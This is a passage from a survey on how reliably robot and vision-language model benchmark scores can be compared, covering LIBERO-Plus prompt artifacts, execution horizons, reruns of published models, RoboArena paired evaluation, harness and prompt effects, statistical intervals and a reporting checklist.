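LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks. In 8,493 of them, the software that altered the scene also added its settings to the instruction. A model may therefore receive the usual sentence about the alphabet soup followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had reported the problem, and Ide and colleagues measured its effect by running each variant with and without the extra text. The table gives results for the Object suite.

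| Model | Text as delivered | Extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| X-VLA | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| SmolVLA | 14.9% | 37.2% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 7.3% | 59.0% |

Across the four suites, removing the text raised SmolVLA's scores by 17.7 to 40.8 points and SmolVLA-LP's by 28.4 to 51.7. None of the other eight models' scores changed by more than 8.2 points. On the Object suite, $\pi_0$ led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points with the original text and trailed it by 12.4 without the text. The original scores were therefore a poor measure of SmolVLA-LP's robustness to new camera angles or lighting.

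Extra text lowers SmolVLA-LP's score even when the text contains no numbers. On a sample of 100 Object variants, the model scored 10.0% with the original text, 62.3% without it, and 11.3% with the same number of ordinary words in its place. On standard LIBERO, adding two neutral words such as "instead presumably" cut its score from 87.4% to 11.4%.

The SmolVLA models fail when a familiar instruction has an unfamiliar ending, but another test shows that they can tell familiar instructions apart. LIBERO's Goal suite has ten tasks in one shared scene, so the researchers could replace each episode's instruction with the one for a different task. All eight models in this test did what the new instruction asked in 76 to 99% of episodes and never did the original task.

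### How long the robot acts before it looks again

Kadam and Parsa note that predicting actions in chunks reduces the build-up of small errors. But a robot carrying out a long chunk can't react if the object slips, so developers have to choose an execution horizon. The models' defaults range from 7 to 50 actions. The table gives success rates at different horizons.

| Model and test | 5 actions | 10 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
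|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO Object | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.6% | – | 83.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO Long | 94.2% | 94.2% | 93.4% | – | 82.0% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO Long | 65.0% | 70.6% | 64.8% | – | 46.8% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO Long | 58.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 91.0% | – |
| X-VLA, SimplerEnv (WidowX arm) | 0.0% | 30.2% | – | 93.8% | – |

The first row shows a simple reason published scores differ. The publicly distributed configuration of $\pi_{0.5}$ uses a horizon of 50, while the LIBERO example in its developers' code uses five. Two laboratories could both follow official material, and one could report 83.2% and the other 97.6% for the same weights.

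Using one action horizon for every evaluation would not resolve these differences. With a horizon of ten actions instead of the default, five models scored between 3.4 and 23.8 points higher on every LIBERO suite, while X-VLA changed little. In SimplerEnv, X-VLA needed long horizons on one robot arm and did best at ten actions on another. The same number of actions also takes a different amount of time on different robots. Ten actions take half a second in LIBERO, which runs at 20 actions per second, but two seconds on the WidowX arm.

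The horizon also affects the results with moved objects. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 85.7% on standard positions and 40.2% on moved ones at its default horizon of 50, compared with 98.2% and 89.5% at a horizon of 10. With every model at its default, X-VLA scored 13.3 points higher than $\pi_{0.5}$ on standard positions and 17.9 points lower on moved ones.

Reversals like this were rare, however. Changing the horizon to 10 for the five models that default to 50 reversed none of 40 comparisons, each between two models on one suite. Removing the stray text reversed 7 of 180, all involving a SmolVLA model. A large lead in a published table therefore usually shows correctly which model scores higher, but the size of the lead is much less reliable.

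### Rerunning published models

Ide and colleagues varied known settings, but an outsider rerunning a published model also has to find the settings that nobody wrote down. Choi and colleagues reran models from six codebases with vla-eval, a harness that runs each benchmark in its own isolated software environment and exchanges images and actions with the model over a network. The table compares the published scores with theirs. CALVIN's score is the average number of tasks that a robot completes in a row.

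| Benchmark | Model | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | X-VLA | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.6 | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| LIBERO | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| LIBERO | DB-CogACT | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| CALVIN | X-VLA | 4.43 | 4.30 |
| CALVIN | DB-CogACT | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| SimplerEnv | X-VLA | 95.8% | 94.8% |
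| SimplerEnv | DB-CogACT | 69.5% | 63.5% |
| SimplerEnv | GR00T N1.6 | 67.7% | 59.7% |

Most of these scores are close. The two large gaps are in SimplerEnv, where scores come from far fewer episodes than in LIBERO, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Getting the scores this close took a lot of investigation, because a single setting could change them drastically.

| What was wrong | Model and test | Effect on success |
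|---|---|---|
| Source of the arm's measured position | X-VLA, LIBERO | 97.8% to 42% |
| Target positions confused with changes in position | – | 0% |
| Convention for writing rotations | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO Long | 95% to 56% |
| Missing position of the robot's hand | GR00T N1.6, SimplerEnv | 30–55% to 0% |
| Missing crop of the camera image | OpenVLA | about 3 points lower |

X-VLA illustrates the second row. It outputs the position the hand should move to, while most of the other models output how far it should move. Both outputs are lists of seven numbers, so the software can't distinguish them. If the controller treats "40 cm from the base" as "move 40 cm", the hand moves another 40 cm with every action.

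The rotation error is subtler. A turn of 270 degrees leaves the hand in the same orientation as a turn of 90 degrees the other way. OpenVLA-OFT's code can use the larger angle, but the first version of vla-eval always converted it to the smaller one. The smaller angle still described the orientation correctly, but the model received numbers unlike those it was trained on.

Choi and colleagues found these faults by comparing intermediate values with those from the developers' code, and they knew what score to aim for. Their results are good evidence that the published scores are attainable with the released weights. They also suggest that if a model had no published score, a tester who got 42% would have no reason to suspect that the true figure was 97.8%.

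The software can also affect which starting scenes a model is tested on. Ide and colleagues found that the evaluation program in LeRobot, a popular robotics library, skips a starting scene after each success, so a model's earlier results determine which scenes come next. With this program, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 97.8% on the Goal suite, compared with 95.2% on the full fixed set of scenes.

Choi and colleagues also built a leaderboard of published scores. An AI agent read 1,704 papers that cite at least one of 17 benchmarks and extracted 657 results for more than 509 models and variants, and a person reviewed every entry. Most models (81%) had results on only one benchmark, while 6% had results on three or more and three models had results on five or more. Most pairs of models therefore share at most one benchmark, and a model with a single score was tested under only one set of conditions. The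 leaderboard doesn't rerun any evaluations, so its scores depend on the settings each paper used.

All of these scores measure whether the robot succeeded, not how. Higham and colleagues used vla-eval to record the movements of three VLAs on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. In some cases, two models had similar success rates under the same change to the scene, but their successful runs looked very different. In one run with a new camera angle, $\pi_{0.5}$ dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which counts the same as a run without the drop.

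### Paired tests on real robots

RoboArena takes a different approach to the problem of unequal conditions. Instead of trying to standardise a test across laboratories, it has each laboratory compare two models side by side. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe the procedure:

1. An evaluator with a suitable robot asks a central server for two models. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
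2. The evaluator arranges a scene of their own choosing and writes an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with one model and then, from as nearly the same starting position as possible, with the other.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which model did better, and explains why.

This setup removes two of the sources of error above. Both models get the same scene and the same instruction, so differences in protocol add almost nothing to the gap between their scores. Developers also run their own models on their own servers, so the evaluator can't feed X-VLA the wrong measurement of the arm's position.

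The server turns the preferences into a ranking. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model $A$ a strength $\theta_A$ and sets

$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

If two models' strengths differ by 1, the stronger model should win about 73% of the time. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly by using the opponents they share. But it assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, and a very easy or very hard task gives little information about which model is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of different groups of tasks, estimated from the preferences alone.

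The first study involved seven institutions, seven models and 612 comparisons. To check the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 episodes, and ranked the models by average progress. RoboArena's paired results matched this "true" ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Part of that advantage is expected, however, because the "true" ranking comes from the same tasks and evaluators as the paired results. A conventional test might do better when judged against an independent ranking.

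RoboArena has since grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 episodes as of 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). If that includes the original 612 sessions of seven episodes each, the other sessions average almost exactly two episodes, as expected from paired tests.

Preferences also reflect differences between models that success rates miss. Evaluators regularly gave two models the same progress score and still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. They would presumably also prefer a robot that never drops the bowl to the one that drops it and picks it up again.

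A few thousand comparisons may be too few to rank models that perform similarly. *AnyRank* (2026) used 20 evaluations of each of seven RoboArena models as a first estimate of their order. The estimate looked good with one outlying model included, but was a poor guide to the order of the other six. The leaderboard still attracts news coverage. In *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, Feng (2026) reported an announcement by the company Spirit AI that its model was the first from China to reach the top. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, RoboArena now marks models with few comparisons, and Spirit AI's was one of them.

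Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they hadn't tested RoboArena against evaluators who try to rig it. In June 2026, Pertsch reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* and said that the maintainers had taken steps against it. Pertsch also wrote that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left assigned comparisons unfinished. A team earns tests of its own model by evaluating others, and it may recognise its own model from the robot's behaviour even when the name is hidden. If it abandoned comparisons that were going badly for its model, the ranking would be biased even if the team reported every finished comparison honestly.

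Simulated rankings partly support RoboArena's. NVIDIA reports that the ranking in its RoboLab simulation correlates strongly with RoboArena's. *MESA* (2026), also a simulated benchmark, found broadly the same order, with one pair of models reversed. But *MESA* had fine-tuned the models for its simulator. Without that fine-tuning, the versions trained on real-robot data succeeded too rarely to be ranked reliably.

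RoboArena can show which of two models people prefer on varied tasks, with each model set up as its developers intended, but it can't easily show why one lost. Evaluators change the scene, the objects and the wording at once, so the data wouldn't reveal that a model fails when an object moves by 8 cm or when an instruction ends in two extra words. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for such questions. *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that the comparisons also use a single type of robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper. A laboratory with a different arm therefore can't assume that the same model would win.

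## Which conventions keep results comparable, and where do they fall short?

RoboArena avoids unequal conditions by running two robot models side by side. But most comparisons use numbers that different teams published months apart, so researchers have adopted conventions meant to make the evaluation conditions $c$ alike.

### A fixed prompt and temperature zero

Many evaluators give every model the same prompt and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding). In principle, the same input then always gives the same output.

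The same model can give different results when run with different software. Verma changed only the code that computes attention, a core operation in these models, and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Rounding errors can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Many of the altered replies may still reach the same answer. But Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running models, with the same weights, prompts and precision. Among papers in that survey that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the program they had used.

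The convention of testing at temperature 0 doesn't work for some models. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, ran every model at temperature 0 except GPT-5, for which the closest available setting was 1. According to MedVision's *Running evaluations*, the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL stop mid-reasoning at temperature 0 without giving an answer, so users should set it to 0.8. For such models, it makes more sense to use the developer's settings, run the test several times and report the average.

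A fixed prompt also has to be fixed in every detail. Verma gave an 8-billion-parameter text model the same five solved examples before 1,000 general-knowledge questions, in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single small change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open text models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between neighbouring models counts as a change, so this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. In zero-shot tests, adding spaces around punctuation left rank correlations of about 0.9, close to the 0.94 that a single neighbour swap among six models gives. Padding the prompt with quotation marks and line breaks had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

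### Shared harnesses

A harness fixes the prompt, settings and scoring script together. The two best-known harnesses for vision-language models are VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval, each with about 400 benchmarks. VLMEvalKit's maintainers also use it to test models, rank those models on the OpenVLM Leaderboard, and let anyone download the detailed results.

Two models tested with the same version of the same harness are much easier to compare than two models from unrelated papers. Scores from different harnesses are harder to compare. In *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, with two harnesses, first using each harness's own prompt for the benchmark and then one general instruction for all benchmarks.

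| Benchmark | lmms-eval, own prompt | lmms-eval, general prompt | VLMEvalKit, own prompt | VLMEvalKit, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| MMStar | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| RealWorldQA (photographs) | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

On RealWorldQA, the harness and the prompt have little effect on scores. On OCRBench, the harnesses differ by more than 50 points, and on POPE, lmms-eval's script gives no credit unless the prompt specifies the required answer format. Lee and colleagues then replaced the scripts with a small model that judges whether a reply matches the reference answer. POPE scores then ranged from 87.1 to 91.5 and OCRBench scores from 84.8 to 86.0, so the scripts had caused nearly all of the disagreement on those two benchmarks. The low MMStar score stayed at 48.0, so the scripts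 don't explain it. The judge agreed with human verdicts on 85% of a test set that over-represented disputed replies.

A harness can also have a fault that affects only one model. On Lee and colleagues' leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13.3 on MMBench, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores 90.3. Random guessing on four options would give about 25, so the likely cause is a fault in the set-up, such as empty or unreadable replies. A reader can catch an error that large but would probably miss a five-point error.

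The harness version matters too. According to VLMEvalKit's release notes, a change to its answer matching in August 2025 slightly raised multiple-choice scores, so results from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. A harness's default settings can also differ from those a model's developers use. For example, a sample configuration in VLMEvalKit's documentation resizes images for a Qwen model to between 1.0 and 12.8 million pixels, while Qwen's own demonstration uses 0.2 to 1.0 million. The larger sizes help with fine detail, as in scanned documents. Another harness, EvalScope, can run a benchmark with its own code or with VLMEvalKit's. EvalScope's *VLMEvalKit* guide warns that the two use different prompts, extraction rules and judging, and advises using only one within a study.

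Leaderboards can omit poor results. VLMEvalKit's maintainers at one time published only some of the results on several benchmarks, including TextVQA and ChartQA, because some models gave no reasonable answers zero-shot. An average over the published results would have overstated the models' overall performance.

### Rerunning the baselines

Few papers rerun the models they compare against, although doing so removes most differences in protocol. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a family of text models, shows how much rerun scores can differ from published ones. Across 18 results, the median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13. Dream-7B, for example, scored 44.5 in the rerun, down from a published 57.9. The scores differed because the researchers used the same text-generation method for every model, while Dream-7B's developers had used their own.

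A rival model's published score and a rerun of that model are both defensible baselines, but the rerun favors the new model if its developers chose settings that suit their own model. They also have little reason to look for the settings that suit the rival. Printing both scores takes one extra column and lets readers judge.

A rerun can differ from the original even when the recipe is public. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three text models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a large public evaluation, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, HELM's recipe selected different questions from the official run because the data software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records contained empty replies from one model, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real replies.

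A named subset, such as "500 questions from POPE", is a standard only if someone publishes the list of questions, not just the rule for drawing them.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly compared its model rankings with HELM's. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others, where a script compares a free-form reply with a label. The gap probably arose because HELM's prompts included solved examples, which show a model the expected format, while the paper's prompts were zero-shot. Only three models appeared in both rankings, so each correlation could take just four values and the averages are rough.

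### Published settings and outputs

All these checks depend on what developers and leaderboards disclose. Batzner and colleagues built a shared format for evaluation results and used it to collect more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and harness logs. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the generation settings and what the score means. Contributors don't have to fill every field, but missing values stay visibly missing instead of being replaced by defaults.

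Much of this information is missing. The service or platform that ran the model is unknown for 98% of the results. Temperature and the limit on reply length are each reported only 23% of the time, averaged over the 31 source formats. These figures come mostly from text models because the format only partly supports multimodal tests, and some of the missing settings may be described in the text of the papers. Even so, readers usually can't reconstruct the run behind a published score.

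Batzner and colleagues warn that laboratories may still leave generation settings out of their own reports on proprietary models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that users who follow the officially recommended set-up often get noticeably different scores from those on the model's page. People are more likely to post when something looks wrong, so the discussions don't show how common the problem is.

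Reasoning effort and tool access now count as evaluation settings. Many current models can search, run code or crop an image while they work. The software that runs these tools is called a harness, as VLMEvalKit is, but it does a different job. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the model Kimi scored 28.1 on 26 multimodal tasks with the Codex harness and 72.7 with OpenClaw, while other models did best with different harnesses. Although 26 tasks is a small sample, a gap of almost 45 points is far beyond chance. A "zero-shot with tools" score therefore describes the model together with its harness.

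Saved outputs are more useful than a list of settings because anyone can score them again under a new rule. Lee and colleagues save the settings, raw replies and extracted answers of every run in one file. Zeng and colleagues also keep the exact prompt after formatting and the model's raw scores for each candidate answer. Verma points out that a complete record makes it possible to rerun and audit an evaluation but does not guarantee that the rerun will produce identical text. Reproducing the text exactly would also require the order and grouping of requests.

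### Separate tables

Papers commonly put zero-shot and few-shot or fine-tuned results in separate tables. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) give a good reason for doing so. They tested small text models on 2,365 school science questions, using 16 combinations of wording and option order, with no examples and with two. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples, but Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points with two.

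Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. They propose a rule that an evaluator can apply before seeing any data. A setting gets its own table if it is part of the reported result's name, as in "two-shot accuracy"; otherwise the evaluator averages over it, as with the order of the options.

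Even under this rule, two papers could both report "two-shot accuracy" in the right table and get different results, because the way the examples are presented can change accuracy. Most of the reversals involved Llama, whose accuracy on the science questions no longer fell when the two examples appeared as earlier turns of a conversation.

### "There Is No Neutral Harness"

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, disputes the assumption behind these conventions that the ranking from an agreed protocol is a fact about the models. The study tested 12 open text models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, the model wrote its answer, with each of four prompt formats paired with six orders of the options. In the other two, a script compared the likelihoods of the options. Parupudi chose only configurations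 that a careful evaluator might use.

Gemma 4 31B scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Four different models came first under at least one configuration.

| Configurations | Number | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Options labelled "A." | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 |
| Options labelled "(A)" | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 |
| Options labelled with digits | 6 | Qwen3 14B in all 6 |
| Instruction to reply with the letter | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in 4, Qwen3 14B in 2 |
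| Likelihood of the options | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B in 1, Mixtral 8x7B in 1 |

The last row is weak evidence because the winning margins are one and three questions. The results with digit labels are much stronger evidence. Gemma led Qwen3 14B by 8 points with "A." labels in the original order, but Qwen led in every order with digit labels. One could reasonably reject likelihood scoring for chat models, but that would still leave 24 configurations and two clear winners.

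Parupudi also identified each model's stable questions, which the model gets right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Neighbouring models on the leaderboard had between 72 and 336 stable questions in common and were practically tied on them. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results on these questions, and four differed on one question. On average, about 96% of the gap between two neighbours came from questions where the outcome depended on the configuration.

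A tie on the stable questions is weak evidence that two neighbouring models are equally good. Suppose one model answers a question correctly in 25 of the 26 configurations and its neighbour does so in three. Neither result is stable, so the question is dropped, although it is good evidence that the first model is better. Requiring the same outcome in all 26 configurations leaves mostly questions that are very easy or very hard for both models, so a tie on them is expected. Parupudi doesn't claim that the models are equal, only that the stable questions don't rank them.

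The study is also limited to text models and multiple-choice questions. It doesn't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so an unknown part of the score swings may come from the scripts that extract answers. But vision-language benchmarks use the same formats and also get unreadable answers, so there is little reason to expect their scores to be steadier.

The results also matter for reduced benchmarks, which keep only the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 most discriminating questions were configuration-dependent for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% across all questions.

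### What a shared protocol can still show

A biased protocol can support a comparison if the bias is similar for both models, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy gives the wrong weight but still shows whether you gained any.

Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes how the ranking of classifiers on ImageNet carries over to other datasets, although their accuracies don't. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the well-known ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

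That is strong evidence about network designs. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that it is weaker for the models in a zero-shot table, because rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. Developers of chat models each use their own data. Parupudi's numbers fit this, although they come from few pairs. Qwen3 32B led the smaller Qwen3 4B by 5.2 points, and the order reversed in one of the 26 configurations. A Gemma model led a Llama model by 5.8 points, and the order reversed in eight of the 26.

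Rankings often stay largely the same when the prompt or judge changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran 15 models on a summarising task with three prompts. More specific prompts raised every model's scores, and the models that changed places were mostly in the middle, where scores were close together. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models go along with false premises, replaced its judge with one from another company. The leading model lost 0.8 points and stayed first, while another lost 4.6.

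A common protocol gives good evidence of large gaps between models, and of changes to one model, such as a new version tested with the old settings. Mixtral's 8.2-point lead over the smallest Llama held in all 26 configurations. When models are only a few points apart, their order depends mostly on the protocol, and *MÖVE* sensibly recommends reading a ranking as broad tiers.

### How much of a gap is chance

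Even under a perfect protocol, scores would have sampling error, because a benchmark is a sample of the possible questions. For a large test, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

A model that scores 60% on 1,730 questions, the size of MMMU-Pro, has an interval of 2.3 points either way.

This rule breaks down for small samples. For an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, Wilson's interval is better:

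$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If one robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials and another in 4 of 10, that is weak evidence that the first is better, because two equally good robots with 11 successes between them would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

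Comparing two models on the same questions is easier, because both face the same hard ones. Only the questions on which exactly one model is right matter. If model A alone is right on $b$ questions and model B alone on $c$, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A leads B by 35 questions out of 1,730, or 2.0 points. If A alone is right on $b = 104$ questions and B alone on $c = 69$, the interval for the lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points and A is probably better. If the models disagree more often, with $b = 277$ and $c = 242$, the interval is −0.6 to 4.6 points and the lead could be due to chance. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone, which is another reason to publish results for every question.

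Questions that share an image are not independent, so Zeng and colleagues resample whole images, each with all its questions. A rough correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per image and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With five questions per image and $\rho = 0.2$, the 2.3 points become 3.1. Questions on the same subject can also be correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied such a correction to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and the models in fourth to seventh place became harder to tell apart.

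A leaderboard also makes many comparisons at once, so some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models on MMLU. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

### Checking two papers against each other

Two hypothetical papers report zero-shot scores on the same benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions about photographs. Paper A's model scores 74.0%, and paper B's scores 68.0%. A reader wants to know which model is better.

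1. **Data exposure.** An appendix to paper A lists the benchmark's training split among the model's instruction-tuning data. The 74.0% is therefore a fine-tuned score. The same appendix reports 70.0% for the version before that training stage, so the reader uses this instead. Without it, the check would end here.
2. **Questions.** Paper B left out 100 questions whose images had failed to load. Paper A's results for each question are public, and its model got 621 of the other 900 right, or 69.0%.
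3. **Input and prompt.** Both papers used full-size images. Paper A asked for a letter alone, and paper B allowed a sentence of reasoning first. No arithmetic can correct for this, so the reader notes it and goes on.
4. **Generation settings.** Both used temperature 0. Paper A's limit was 16 tokens and paper B's was 512, and neither model's replies hit the limit.
5. **Scoring rule.** Paper B's script marked unreadable answers wrong. Paper A's script picked a random option for them, which happened 72 times and was right 18 times. Without those 18, model A has 603 correct answers, or 67.0%.

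| After checking | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as published) | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| Data exposure | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Questions | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Scoring rule | 67.0% | 68.0% |

Model B is now ahead by one point. Paper B published no per-question results, so the reader has to treat the two scores as independent, which gives an interval of about 4.3 points either way. The difference in prompts could add several more points in either direction, so the papers don't show which model is better. If model A's weights are public, running it on 900 questions with paper B's prompt and script would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty.

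### A reporting checklist

| Report | Because |
|---|---|
| Whether training included any part of the benchmark | Two detectors with high "zero-shot" scores on COCO had trained on it |
| The list of questions, with the benchmark's version | One HELM recipe selected different questions on a rerun by Batzner and colleagues |
| The exact prompt, with option labels and the order of any examples | Reordering five examples moved a score from 35.8% to 69.8% in Verma's test |
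| Image size, or the number of video frames | GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-VL on small images and trailed it on large ones |
| Temperature, reasoning mode, length limit and the share of replies cut off | The same model scored 0.08% with 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024 in another of Verma's tests |
| Any tools, and the program that ran them | Kimi scored 28.1 with one program and 72.7 with another |
| The harness and its version | OCRBench scores differed by over 50 points between two harnesses |
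| The scoring rule, the non-compliance rate and a score under a second rule | The fallback rule alone was worth up to 22 points in the audit by Hasan and Lwowski |
| For robots, the execution horizon and the source of position readings | The same $\pi_{0.5}$ weights scored 83.2% or 97.6%, depending on the horizon |
| Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned scores separately | Averaging two settings hid 15 of the 16 reversals that Li and Ni found |
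| The number of questions or trials, an interval and the result for each question | Three of eight gaps between neighbours on a public ranking were not significant |
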